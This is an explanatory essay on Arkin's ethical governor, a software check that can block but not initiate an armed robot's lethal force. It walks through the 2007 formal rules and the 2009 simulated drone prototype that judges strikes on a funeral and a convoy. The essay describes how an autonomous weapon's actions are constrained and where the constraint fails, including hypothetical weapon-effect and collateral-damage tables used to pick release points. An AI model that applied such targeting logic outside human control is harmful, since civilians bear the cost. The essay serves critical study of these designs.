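# Arkin's ethical governor: a check that can withhold a robot's lethal force but not start it

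## Armed robots and the rules of war before the governor

The ethical governor is software that sits between an armed robot's controller and its weapons. When the controller proposes a lethal action, the governor checks it against encoded rules. The action goes through only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule requires it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the governor in 2007, and in 2009 he and two colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated robot aircraft.

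Arkin took the name from the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine. Two weighted balls spin with the engine. As it speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine down. In Arkin's analogy, the robot's controller is the engine, and the limits are on ethics instead of speed. The analogy only partly fits, because Watt's governor also opens the valve to speed up an engine that is running too slowly. Arkin's governor can withhold lethal force, but it cannot initiate force that the controller has not proposed.

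### Arkin's hypothesis

Weapons that fire without a person approving each shot existed before the governor. Arkin's chapter in UNODA (2017), a collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists fire-and-forget missiles, mines and close-in weapon systems (the automatic guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles). At least 30 countries had such weapons or were developing them. Arkin defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack a selected target without a human starting or confirming the attack. Roboticists use "autonomy" to mean only that people have handed a decision to a machine they programmed beforehand, whereas philosophers may use it to mean free will. A commander still gives the robot its mission, as they would a soldier.

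The US Army Research Office paid for Arkin's project under a contract that began in July 2006. His final report to that office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), gives the project two objectives. The first was to find out what soldiers, policymakers, robotics researchers and the general public thought of lethal robots. The second, which Arkin described as an artificial "conscience", was to build an ethical code into a robot's controller so that the robot would follow the laws of war, its rules of engagement and the military's code of conduct.

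In the opinion survey, which closed in October 2007, 56% of respondents objected to an autonomous robot taking human life in open warfare or covert operations. But 59% thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, which is close to what a governor would let it do. The results are a poor guide to general public opinion because the typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties from the United States or Western Europe who already liked robots.

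Arkin's engineering rested on a claim he made to The New York Times in November 2008, that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". The publisher of his *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* reprints the quotation. He does not expect robots to be perfect. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts from the fact that a robot need not protect itself. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a figure is armed may shoot first, whereas a robot can wait, even at the risk of being destroyed. A robot also need not have anger or fear. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also cites better sensors, faster use of information from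 many sources, and the possibility that soldiers would behave better beside a robot that reports violations.

Arkin relied on a survey from Iraq for the human side of the comparison. Between late August and early October 2006, a US Army mental health team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. It was the first such team to ask about battlefield ethics. Arkin reports that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About 10% admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging Iraqi property. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants as those with low levels. 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

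The survey did not prompt the project, since the team began its fieldwork after the army contract had started. It is decent evidence that soldiers' conduct could be better, and if anything the self-reported mistreatment is probably too low. But it is not evidence that robots would do better. The result about anger supports Arkin on one point, that a machine without anger lacks one known cause of abuse, but such a machine can still mistake a farmer with a shovel for a fighter with a rifle. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve, and he designed the governor on the assumption that somebody will solve it. In a UNODA publication eight years after the prototype, he still put ethical autonomy on the battlefield "likely a decade or two away".

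### How a robot gets from sensing to action

Arkin designed the governor for a robot with a hybrid deliberative/reactive architecture. A robot's architecture is the arrangement of programs that connects its sensors to its motors and any weapons. The hybrid kind combines two older approaches. Deliberative robots plan with a stored model of the world, so they can look ahead but are slow to handle unexpected events. Reactive robots tie each movement closely to what their sensors detect at that moment. They respond quickly but make little use of maps or of changes in what their users want.

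Arkin and MacKenzie's *Planning to Behave* describes one such hybrid, the Autonomous Robot Architecture. A mission planner deals with the purpose of the whole trip, and a navigator draws a route through a stored map as a chain of straight legs. For each leg, a third program, the pilot, selects a few simple behaviours and the perceptual routines they need, and sets the strength of each behaviour. Planning then stops, and the behaviours all run at once without consulting the map. One pulls the robot towards the goal, another pushes it away from nearby obstacles, and the robot moves according to the sum of these forces. If it cannot reach the goal this way, the planner starts again, first with the map the robot has built along the way and then with the original one.

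Arkin and MacKenzie's system moved an unarmed, wheeled robot arm around obstacles. The armed version keeps the same flow. Perception assigns each object of interest a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" or "noncombatant" and λ measures how certain the label is. People set a threshold, τ, for each class before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack the object, but it may move closer or change its angle to get a better look.

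Suppose a robot aircraft is flying to search an area for enemy vehicles, following a route planned by its deliberative system. Its perception system labels three trucks as combatant, with a certainty above the threshold. The behavioural controller, which turns what the robot senses into a response, then outputs a proposal to fire a missile at them. Arkin calls this proposal the overt response and writes it as ρ. Without a governor, ρ would go straight to the actuators (the motors and release mechanisms that carry out actions), and the robot would fire the missile.

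The governor sits between the controller and the actuators. If it blocks the missile, it notifies the deliberative system, which can replan much as it would if the robot had run into a wall. By then, other parts of the robot have already treated the trucks as a target worth attacking. The governor can check that judgment against its rules and whatever evidence reaches it, but it does not make the judgment itself.

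### The laws of war and the rules of engagement

Most of the rules come from the laws of war (international humanitarian law), the treaties and customs that limit how armed forces may fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Arkin's design draws on four principles. Military necessity allows the force an army needs to defeat its enemy, unless another rule of war forbids it. Humanity forbids suffering, injury and destruction beyond what a legitimate military purpose requires. Discrimination, which lawyers more often call distinction, requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians, the wounded, the surrendered and protected places such as hospitals. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

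These four principles are connected. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) derives proportionality and distinction from necessity, humanity and honor. The principles also apply to different parts of a decision. If a mortar crew is firing from the yard of a house with a family inside, discrimination establishes only that the crew is a lawful target and the family is not. Whether the attack may go ahead then depends on the military value of destroying the mortar and the danger to the family. If the crew surrenders, it is no longer a lawful target.

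For a programmer, discrimination at least resembles the familiar problem of sorting objects into classes. Proportionality is harder, because the law gives no unit for comparing a dead civilian with a silenced mortar. Arkin's chapter in UNODA concedes that, in machine ethics generally, the rules are abstract, their terms are open to interpretation, and two of them may conflict in a particular situation. Even a rule that clearly applies may be too vague to determine what the machine should do next.

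Rules of engagement are closer to what a program can use. They are a military's own orders about when, where and against whom its forces may or must fight. Some stay in force across operations, and commanders write others for a single mission. They must comply with the laws of war but can be much stricter. For example, the law might allow a strike on an enemy truck near a village while that week's orders rule out any strike within a kilometre of the village. Rules of engagement can also require force, for instance against any mortar crew firing from inside a marked zone. In the governor, the laws of war therefore supply only prohibitions, while rules of engagement supply both prohibitions and obligations.

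Arkin also adopts a moral demand that goes beyond simply weighing civilian harm against military gain. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to medieval Catholic theology, concerns acts with a good effect and a foreseen bad one, such as bombing an arms factory and killing the people next door. It permits the act under four conditions:

- The act is legitimate in itself.
- Its direct effect is morally acceptable.
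- The person acting aims only at that effect, and the harm is neither the goal nor the means to it.
- The good is large enough to make up for the harm.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer objected that this was too easy to satisfy, because a commander can sincerely want no civilians to die and still do nothing to save them. He therefore rewrote the condition about aims. The attacker must intend both to hit the target and to reduce the foreseeable harm as far as possible, accepting risks or losses to do so. Arkin calls this the principle of double intention. In one of Walzer's cases, from the First World War, British soldiers cleared cellars by throwing bombs into them. Some shouted a warning first, in case there were civilians below, although this gave any Germans down there a chance to come out shooting.

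Double intention suits a robot better than double effect does, for two reasons. A program has no sincere wishes to inspect, but it can search for a way to hit the same target with less harm around it. And the sacrifice Walzer asks of soldiers is mostly to risk their own lives, while a robot has no life to risk. This is Arkin's point about self-protection again, which I find the most persuasive part of his case.

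### Forbidden, permissible and obligatory actions

To turn such rules into something a program can evaluate, Arkin borrows from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. It sorts actions with three terms, and any one of them is enough to define the others. Write F(a) for "action a is forbidden", P(a) for "a is permissible" and O(a) for "a is obligatory". Then:

- P(a) = not F(a): an action is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden.
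- O(a) = F(not a): an action is obligatory exactly when it is forbidden to leave it undone.
- O(a) implies P(a): in a consistent set of rules, whatever is obligatory is also permissible.

So every action is either forbidden or permissible. Some permissible actions are obligatory, and the rest are optional, meaning the robot may do them or not. Suppose the three trucks are lawful targets far from any civilian, so it is permissible for the aircraft to fire on them. Firing is obligatory if the mission's orders include destroying enemy trucks in that area, and optional if the orders don't cover trucks. Arkin's governor blocks optional attacks as well as forbidden ones, a choice he had to argue for in 2007.

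A program can test an action only against prohibitions that somebody has written down and switched on, so it would classify as permissible an atrocity that nobody had thought to write a rule against.

The third relation also holds less reliably in war than in logic, because it assumes that the rules don't conflict. A mission order might oblige the aircraft to destroy a truck that has since parked against a mosque, where a rule protecting cultural property forbids the strike. Arkin settles such conflicts by making prohibitions inviolable. The governor tests prohibitions first, and any that applies overrides every obligation.

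Arkin also departs from textbook deontic logic by the way he treats obligations. Under the second relation, an obligation to fire makes it forbidden to hold fire, but the governor does not apply this rule. If the orders oblige an attack on the trucks and the controller proposes none, the governor has nothing to evaluate and the aircraft does not attack.

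## 2007: why the governor judges proposals and demands an obligation to fire

Arkin laid out this one-sided check in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a 117-page technical report that Georgia Tech issued in 2007 as GIT-GVU-07-11. He described these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision", as quoted in Schneier (2008), *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. The core of the design is a page or two of simple set notation, which explains why the governor waits for somebody else to propose an attack and why it turns down attacks that the law would allow.

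### What reaches the governor

Arkin describes each behaviour as a mapping, β, from a stimulus to a response r. A stimulus is one of the (p, λ) pairs from the perception system, and the behaviour does nothing if λ is below the threshold τ:

β(p, λ) = ∅ if λ < τ, and r otherwise.

The symbol ∅ stands for the null response. Each behaviour has a gain (a number that sets the weight of its response), and a coordination function merges the weighted responses into the overt response ρ. On the aircraft looking for enemy trucks, one behaviour might follow the route, another hold the altitude and a third attack. The merged result could be "bank left, stay at 3,000 metres, release a missile". Only the last part is lethal, so a program can remove it without changing the flight commands.

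The robot responds to a situation, S, which is only the list of stimuli it has at that moment. If three army trucks and three civilian trucks in similar paint produce the same classes with the same certainties, the robot is in the same situation both times, and the same rules apply to both groups. All the definitions that follow have this limit.

### The sets of responses

Arkin sorts the robot's possible responses into five sets. The P in their names is a capital rho.

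- P contains every overt response the robot can produce, in every situation it can tell apart.
- P<sub>lethal</sub> is the part of P with a component intended to be lethal.
- P<sub>l-ethical</sub> is the part of P<sub>lethal</sub> that satisfies C, the set of encoded rules.
- P<sub>l-unethical</sub> = P<sub>lethal</sub> − P<sub>l-ethical</sub>, which is all the other lethal responses.
- P<sub>permissible</sub> = P − P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, which is everything that remains once the unethical lethal responses are gone.

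Each member of these sets is a response in a particular situation, so the same missile release can belong to P<sub>l-ethical</sub> while the trucks are on an empty road and to P<sub>l-unethical</sub> once they stop beside a clinic. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin and Briggs, 2010), a set of slides for a robotics course, quotes the definitions of the lethal and the ethical lethal responses. All the moral content of these definitions comes from C, so whoever writes C decides what "ethical" means.

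The "l" stands for "lethal", and Arkin warns that it means only that. If a robot blocks an ambulance or drives through a farmer's only crop, its response is nonlethal and therefore permissible under the definition. Running somebody over on the way somewhere is also permissible, because the definition covers only responses intended to be lethal. Arkin was building a control on weapons, and these cases need some other safeguard.

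### Requirements A to E

The controller of an armed robot then has to meet five requirements:

- A, the ethical situation requirement. Lethal force may result only in situations that the rules cover. If the robot carries out a lethal ρ in S, then C covers S.
- B, the ethical response requirement. Whatever the robot carries out must be permissible: ρ ∈ P<sub>permissible</sub>.
- C, the prohibition of unethical responses. For any ρ in P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, the system must replace ρ with ∅, or transform it into some ρ′ in P<sub>permissible</sub>, or have a controller that could never have produced it.
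- D, the obligated lethality requirement. If the robot carries out a lethal ρ in S, then at least one rule from the rules of engagement obliges lethal force in S.
- E, compliance with *jus in bello*, the law on conduct within a war. The rules in C must themselves secure discrimination and proportionality, including the principle of double intention.

The five requirements are not fully independent. B describes what the system may output, and C describes how to produce it. D implies A, because if a rule obliges lethal force in a situation, the rules cover that situation. E differs from the other four because it binds the people who write the rules. A program can check that a proposed strike breaks none of its rules, but it cannot check whether those rules adequately represent the Geneva Conventions. In his later case for ethical autonomy, Arkin still listed translating treaties into "machine-usable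 representations" among the unsolved problems.

### Permission to fire

The test itself fits on one line. Divide C into prohibitions, C<sub>forbidden</sub>, and obligations, C<sub>obligate</sub>, and write c(S) when the condition in rule c is met in situation S. Then permission to fire, PTF, is:

PTF(S) ⇔ {∀c ∈ C<sub>forbidden</sub> : ¬c(S)} ∧ {∃c ∈ C<sub>obligate</sub> : c(S)}

The robot has permission to fire exactly when no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. A proposed attack can therefore fall into four cases, and the aircraft releases a weapon in only one of them.

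| | An obligation applies | No obligation applies |
|---|---|---|
| No prohibition applies | Permission to fire | Blocked |
| A prohibition applies | Blocked | Blocked |

The formula therefore bans lethal force by default. If a robot's memory contains no rules, the first half of the formula is true because there are no prohibitions, but the second half is false because there is no obligation, so the robot may not fire. Loading all the laws of war would not change this, because in this design they supply only prohibitions. The weapons stay locked until somebody enters an obligation for the mission and activates it.

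Arkin relates the ban on firing in uncovered situations to the closed world assumption, a convention from logic and databases that a statement counts as false unless the records show it to be true. For example, a traveller who finds no 3.10 train on a railway timetable concludes that there isn't one. Likewise, the robot may not respond with lethal force in a situation that C does not cover, even though no rule forbids it.

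Requiring an obligation to fire repairs much of the weakness in a plain list of prohibitions, which would permit any atrocity that nobody had foreseen. But obligations are general. Suppose the orders oblige the robot to attack any identified enemy vehicle inside a marked zone, and a truck there is carrying prisoners. The sensors cannot see the prisoners, and nobody wrote a rule for this case. The obligation applies and no prohibition does, so Arkin's formula permits the robot to fire. The requirement protects people only when the robot can recognise that a situation is unusual.

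### Three ways to deal with an unethical response

Requirement C gives three remedies for a proposal in P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, and they happen at different points.

The simplest remedy is to replace the proposal with the null action. If the controller proposes firing a missile and the proposal fails the check, the aircraft doesn't fire. A second remedy is to replace the proposal with an acceptable action. Arkin suggests a stock nonlethal manoeuvre, or the original response without its lethal component, so the aircraft still banks left and holds its altitude. The replacement can also be lethal if it satisfies the rules, as when a smaller weapon would destroy the trucks without reaching the clinic.

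The third remedy comes earlier, when designers build the rules into the behaviours themselves so that the attack behaviour never outputs a forbidden strike. Arkin assigns this to a separate part of the architecture, called ethical behavioural control.

The governor uses the first two. Arkin calls it a "transformer/suppressor" of lethal action that the system has generated, and the summary in Arkin's final report to the army lists "post facto suppression of unethical behavior" as the first of the 2007 recommendations, with behavioural design second. Write G for what the governor does to a response in situation S. Then:

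- if ρ is nonlethal, G(ρ) = ρ;
- if ρ is lethal and satisfies the rules, with PTF(S) true, G(ρ) = ρ;
- otherwise, G(ρ) is ∅ or a permissible ρ′.

The first line is the reason the governor cannot start an attack: a nonlethal response goes straight through, including "carry on along the route".

Under requirement D, the robot can fire only if an obligation exists, but none of the five requirements forces it to fire when one does. In the governor, an obligation works as permission to fire, which a commander has to give in advance and which lapses whenever a prohibition applies.

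### Why a lawful attack is not enough

Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* describes well-known cases of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. In one, the poet Robert Graves was sniping from a British trench in the First World War when he saw through his telescopic sight a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to the sergeant beside him. The sergeant could lawfully shoot, because the German had not surrendered, was not wounded, and was therefore still a combatant.

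Suppose an armed robot in that trench has orders that oblige it to fire on any machine-gun crew that opens fire on the British line. Its controller correctly labels the bather a combatant, with high certainty, and proposes to shoot. No civilians are near, and no prohibition applies. A governor that required only permission would allow the shot. Arkin's also requires an obligation to fire. It blocks the shot because the orders cover machine-gun crews in action, and the bather isn't in one.

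The result resembles mercy, though the governor has no concept of it. If the orders had required firing on every enemy soldier seen in that sector, the governor would have allowed the shot. Graves made his decision at the trench while looking at the man, whereas whoever writes the governor's orders decides in advance, perhaps days before and for a whole class of targets.

Arkin wanted that transfer. He thought a battlefield robot, like a soldier, should apply the rules that people have already settled in the laws of war and the rules of engagement, rather than work out its own beliefs about when killing is right. But the law permits a great many attacks that it does not require, and human soldiers regularly choose among them based on caution, tactics, pity or dislike. A robot that needed only permission to attack would also have to choose, and its rules would not settle the choice. Requiring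 an obligation removes that choice, because the robot then attacks only in cases that a commander has specified.

Requiring an obligation to fire also holds the robot to a stricter standard than a soldier, who may be permitted to fire without being obliged to. This fits the project's opinion survey, in which Arkin reports that 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. Military respondents and policymakers were more inclined than roboticists and the general public to want the same standards for both. That difference matters because military people would write the obligations.

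Writing rules for Arkin's robot would also be unfamiliar work, because rules of engagement mostly grant authority. They tell troops that they may engage a vehicle that fails to stop, or a person who shows hostile intent, and leave the decision to the person on the spot. The robot can't fire on permission alone, so someone preparing its mission must go through the list and decide which permissions to turn into obligations.

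Shooting the bather is permissible in deontic logic, since nothing forbids it, but in Arkin's system a permissible response is either nonlethal or an ethical lethal response that some rule obliges. The shot therefore falls outside P<sub>permissible</sub>, and the subtraction that defines the sets leaves it in P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, along with massacres. The label "unethical" there covers both crimes and lawful acts that nobody ordered. A log of blocked attacks would have to record the two separately, or an operator could not tell a robot that keeps proposing war crimes from one that keeps proposing lawful attacks nobody ordered.

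### Why the check comes after the proposal

Arkin justifies this arrangement partly with the medical maxim "first, do no harm", which he takes to mean that a robot without sufficient certainty about its target may not use lethal force. The governor can always comply, because ∅ is always available. It does not have to determine what the robot should do instead of firing, because the deliberative system can do that.

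The preference for applying rules over deriving them also supports having the governor judge proposals rather than make them. If the ethical task is to compare a proposed act with a fixed list of rules, a separate component can do it without a theory of ethics or goals of its own. A component that chose whom to attack would need a way to rank targets and some account of the attack's purpose.

Arkin also relies on lethality as a trigger. A general problem in machine ethics is that a program has to detect a moral question before it can reason about it. A household robot might wrong its owner by repeating a remark to a visitor, and nothing in the act of speaking distinguishes that remark from the many harmless ones before it. On an armed robot, the attempt to release a weapon is a definite event in the software. Arkin treats lethal force as a privileged response, so any request for it automatically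 sets off an ethical evaluation, and the governor can stay inactive the rest of the time. The trigger is clear because it is narrow, but it misses a series of harmless-looking moves that together leave someone in danger, a limitation that critics later raised.

Arkin's engineering argument is that the governor is a "bolt-on" component. He formally counts it as part of the deliberative system, but it depends so little on the other deliberative parts that designers could attach it to a purely reactive robot, which has no planner. He describes it as an intentional bottleneck that forces a "second opinion" before the robot uses lethal force.

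The value of the governor's check depends on how independent it is of the controller. The governor adds a test against the rules and can draw on intelligence from the wider military network, but it relies on the same perception system as the controller to identify the target.

Separate rules are also practical. Programmers can write them one at a time and switch them on or off for a given mission, and the formula makes the effect of each change predictable. A new prohibition can only reduce the situations in which the robot may fire, and a new obligation can only increase them. Adding a prohibition carelessly therefore makes the robot less effective, while adding an obligation carelessly may get people killed, so it makes sense to guard the two differently. Arkin gives the strongest protection to the laws of war, which nobody may change without special "two-key" permission. The obligations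 change with every mission and are stored in short-term memory, which lacks that protection.

Responsibility is the last of his stated reasons. When the governor blocks an attack, it shows the operator which rule the attack might have broken, and each rule has a human-readable description. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, add that the robot should never set a rule aside. Walzer had argued that a political community facing imminent catastrophe might have to override the laws of war. Arkin and his co-authors reserve any such decision for humans, who take on the responsibility when they make it. A robot that cannot make exceptions simplifies the inquiry after a bad strike. Either the rules allowed the strike, and somebody wrote or activated those rules, or a person overrode them, or part of the system failed. System failure is the hard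 case, and the rules help little with it, because if perception mistook a tractor for a launcher, every rule may have worked as its author intended.

Arkin recommended both catching bad proposals and never producing them, and none of this is an argument that catching them is better. The case for starting with the governor has to be inferred, but there is reasonable evidence for it. Arkin's list of unsolved problems includes finding mechanisms to ensure that behaviours "only provide responses within rigorously defined ethical boundaries", which describes his third remedy. When he told the army what the project had implemented, he listed a governor, an adviser on responsibility and a model of guilt, but not ethical behavioural control.

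There is also a technical reason to put a check at the end. The overt response, ρ, exists only after the coordination function has merged the behaviours. An attack behaviour might propose firing a missile that would be lawful from the aircraft's present position, while another behaviour is turning the aircraft so that the blast would hit a row of houses. Each behaviour may be acceptable alone, but only a check on the merged ρ covers what the robot is about to do. Even a controller with the rules built in would therefore have a use for a final check.

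### The cost of holding fire

Arkin acknowledges that a governor can inhibit a robot so much that it no longer does its job. Prohibitions can only rule actions out, so he relies on the rules of engagement to supply enough obligations for the mission to succeed. He wants the ethical gains "ideally without eroding mission performance", which allows that some performance may be lost.

The governor can block too many attacks even when every prohibition is sensible. Suppose the robot has 20 active prohibitions, and sensor errors cause each one, independently, to block 2% of lawful, obligatory attacks. The chance that such an attack passes all 20 is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%, so the governor blocks about a third of the attacks it should allow. With 50 prohibitions, it blocks nearly two-thirds. These numbers are invented, and real errors would not be independent, but each prohibition added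 to protect civilians also adds a way for the governor to block a lawful attack by mistake.

Whether a wrongly blocked attack is tolerable depends on who could be harmed. If the robot is alone, it may be the only loss. But when it is covering a platoon, the soldiers are in danger too, and Arkin's argument from self-sacrifice does not extend to them.

By some accounts, armies have already coped with many soldiers who were reluctant to shoot. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of the American soldiers he asked about in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since doubted that Marshall counted so carefully. Arkin also cites a study of the Korean War which found that half of F-86 fighter pilots never fired their guns. If figures like these are even roughly right, a force can win even if it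 often holds its fire. But Arkin presents them as evidence of how hard it is to turn people into fighters, and an army that sees reluctance to shoot as a defect in its soldiers is unlikely to buy robots that often withhold fire.

Commanders are more likely to respond by writing broader obligations. A commander whose robot keeps withholding useful shots can replace "engage mortar crews firing from the marked zone" with "engage combatants in the marked zone". The new order also meets requirement D, and the governor enforces it in the same way. The prohibitions still stop the robot from firing on a hospital that it recognises as one. But it will shoot the man in the bath, because the broader order removes most of the extra restraint that Arkin gained by demanding more than permission.

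## 2009: how the prototype judges a proposed strike

Two years after Arkin published his definitions, his laboratory had a working program based on them. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe the prototype and two attacks it judged. They built the prototype in MissionLab, software the laboratory uses to carry out plans with real or simulated robots. These tests used only a simulated robot.

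The robot is an unmanned aircraft on a hunter-killer mission, flying a fixed route to find and attack enemy forces. It has orders to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones marked by the mission planners. The first zone contains a cemetery, and the second a hospital and an apartment building. The aircraft carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 guided bombs.

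In the first zone, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in the cemetery. In the second, it finds an enemy convoy with the hospital to the west, the apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Both times, the perception system identifies the enemy with enough certainty and the controller proposes an attack. The governor blocks the attack on the funeral. It allows the attack on the convoy after choosing a release point for the bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

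### Turning the proposal into evidence

The controller's proposal, ρ, goes first to the evidence generator. This program also receives the sensor data, information about the target, the boundaries of the kill zones and any intelligence from outside the robot. It turns these inputs into short statements about the robot and the target. For the funeral, these include "target within kill zone", "target is discriminated" (perception has identified it well enough), "target in proximity of a cultural landmark" and "target is a muster" (a gathering of troops).

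The generator puts the statements on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. It recomputes them each time a proposal arrives, so an approval doesn't carry over. If the convoy drives on and stops beside a school, the governor uses a new set of statements to judge the next proposal to attack it.

Perception gives each label a certainty, λ, but the prototype's rules use propositional logic, in which a statement is either true or false, so the conversion loses information. If the threshold for "combatant" were 0.90, targets with certainties of 0.91 and 0.99 would both produce "target is discriminated", and the difference between them would not be available to the rules.

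The design also called for the governor to reassess the target's identification. It would use intelligence from the Global Information Grid, the US military's information network, to update the certainty that perception had labelled the target correctly. Arkin and colleagues had not yet chosen a method for this update, but they expected it to be probabilistic.

### What a rule looks like

While the evidence generator describes the situation, the constraint marshaller collects the rules. It queries two databases, one holding the laws of war and the other the rules of engagement for the current mission, and retrieves every rule that somebody has switched on. The rule that decides the funeral case has this record:

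| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The format also has a classification field, with values such as "discrimination" or "proportionality", which the program uses only to put the rules in order. The decision depends on the logical form, and the descriptions are only for the operator.

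Somebody has to make sure that the logical form means the same as the description, and here the two differ slightly. The description protects cultural property, but the logical form protects any identified target near such property, even if the robot could hit the target without damaging the property. A tank parked close to a museum would be safe from the aircraft's most precise weapon. The record also has no exceptions, although a cultural site can lose its legal protection if the enemy is using it to fight. A mortar crew firing from a cemetery would therefore be protected too.

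Both differences make the robot hold its fire more often than the law requires, which is the safer way to err, at least for civilians. The rule doesn't specify how many metres count as "proximity", so whoever programs the evidence generator has to decide.

The first half of the logical form is also odd, because it makes the prohibition apply only if perception has identified the target. Taken alone, the rule would not forbid firing at an unidentified figure beside a church. The prototype avoids this only because it tests identification before it checks any prohibition.

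### The order of the tests

The constraint interpreter, a small logic program written in Lisp, compares the statements on the blackboard with the rules. It runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. Each proposal then has to pass four tests:

1. **Discrimination.** Perception must have identified the target with sufficient certainty. If it hasn't, the robot doesn't fire.
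2. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition must come out false. If one is true, the robot doesn't fire.
3. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must come out true. If none does, the robot doesn't fire and continues its mission.
4. **Proportionality.** The collateral damage estimator must find a weapon and a release point that break no prohibition and cause an acceptable amount of harm.

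If the proposal fails the second or third test, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the last component before the aircraft's actuators. The permitter then removes the lethal behaviour, and the aircraft resumes its mission. The deliberative system receives a list of the rules the proposal failed, so the robot or a human commander can plan something else.

The second and third tests are the two halves of Arkin's 2007 formula for permission to fire. The formula requires both, so their order doesn't affect which attacks are permitted, but it does affect what happens after a refusal. If a prohibition rules out the attack, the algorithm checks whether the target has surrendered or is wounded. If so, it reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem and replans. If the attack is refused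 only because no obligation calls for it, the algorithm continues the mission.

The proposed attack on the funeral passes the first test because the soldiers are inside the kill zone and the perception system has identified them. It fails the second because the prototype counts a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the statements on the blackboard make both parts of the cultural property rule true. The interpreter then sends its suppression message, and the aircraft flies on without attacking.

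Most people would want this result, but the funeral had little to do with it. None of the statements Arkin and colleagues list mentions mourning or burial. If the same soldiers had buried their dead in an open field inside the kill zone, with no landmark nearby, the cultural property rule would not have stopped the attack. The prototype would have gone on to check for an obligation and then for a suitable weapon. Protecting funerals as such would require a rule about them and a perception system that could recognise a funeral.

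The kill zone was a second weakness in the scenario, which the governor happened to correct. The planners had included a cemetery in the area where the aircraft could attack, and the law-of-war rule overrode them. A fixed list of prohibitions can catch such an oversight (or decision) by the people who wrote the mission's orders, but only for places that somebody has marked on the robot's map or that its sensors can recognise.

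### Choosing a weapon

The convoy passes the first three tests. Perception has identified it, no prohibition applies, and the orders contain the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged". At this stage, the cemetery blocked the attack on the soldiers, but the nearby hospital doesn't block the attack on the convoy. The prototype's rule about cultural property depends on where the target is, whereas its rule about hospitals depends on what the weapon would damage. The governor can therefore search for a way to attack the convoy without damaging the hospital, but it never does the same for the soldiers and the cemetery.

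The search is the job of the collateral damage estimator. It needs to know what each weapon can do, so the team gave it a set of figures, which they describe as hypothetical. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Combatant damage radius | Noncombatant damage radius | Structural damage radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
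| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The prototype could also use a chain gun, which is an automatic cannon, and a second kind of 500-pound bomb, the GBU-38, but the aircraft in these two scenarios carried neither. By these figures, the much larger bomb is four and a half times as likely as the missile to neutralise the convoy, but it endangers noncombatants over an area 10,000 times as large, more than a square kilometre.

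The estimator begins with the most effective weapon. It checks every release point from which that weapon would neutralise the target, and rejects any that would violate a prohibition. It then calculates what the report calls "carnage" for each remaining point, combining structural damage with casualties among noncombatants, friendly forces and combatants, and keeps the point with the least. The report gives no weights for these items, so it is unclear how the program compares a ruined building with a dead civilian.

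The estimator then checks whether even this smallest amount of harm is too much for the target. For that it uses the target's military necessity rating, a number from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and another table of hypothetical values:

| Military necessity rating | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the harm is acceptable, the estimator returns the weapon and release point. If the harm is too great, or if every release point violates a prohibition, the estimator repeats the search with the next most effective weapon. When no weapons remain, it returns a failure, and the governor blocks the attack.

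The law provides no unit for comparing military gain with civilian harm, so the prototype uses this table. The table makes the comparison easy to compute and inspect, but somebody must still make the hard judgments that a convoy is worth a 2 and that a death in a taxi is "low" damage, and the table provides no way to check them. The report describes the rating in the convoy scenario as "relatively low" at one point and as "moderate" at another.

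At a rating of 1, the robot may not cause any collateral damage. At 5, the table sets no limit, so the proportionality test can never stop an attack because of civilian deaths, however many there are, and only the prohibitions can still block it. Ratings 3 and 4 have the same limit, so choosing one over the other makes no difference to the test.

### Where the bomb lands

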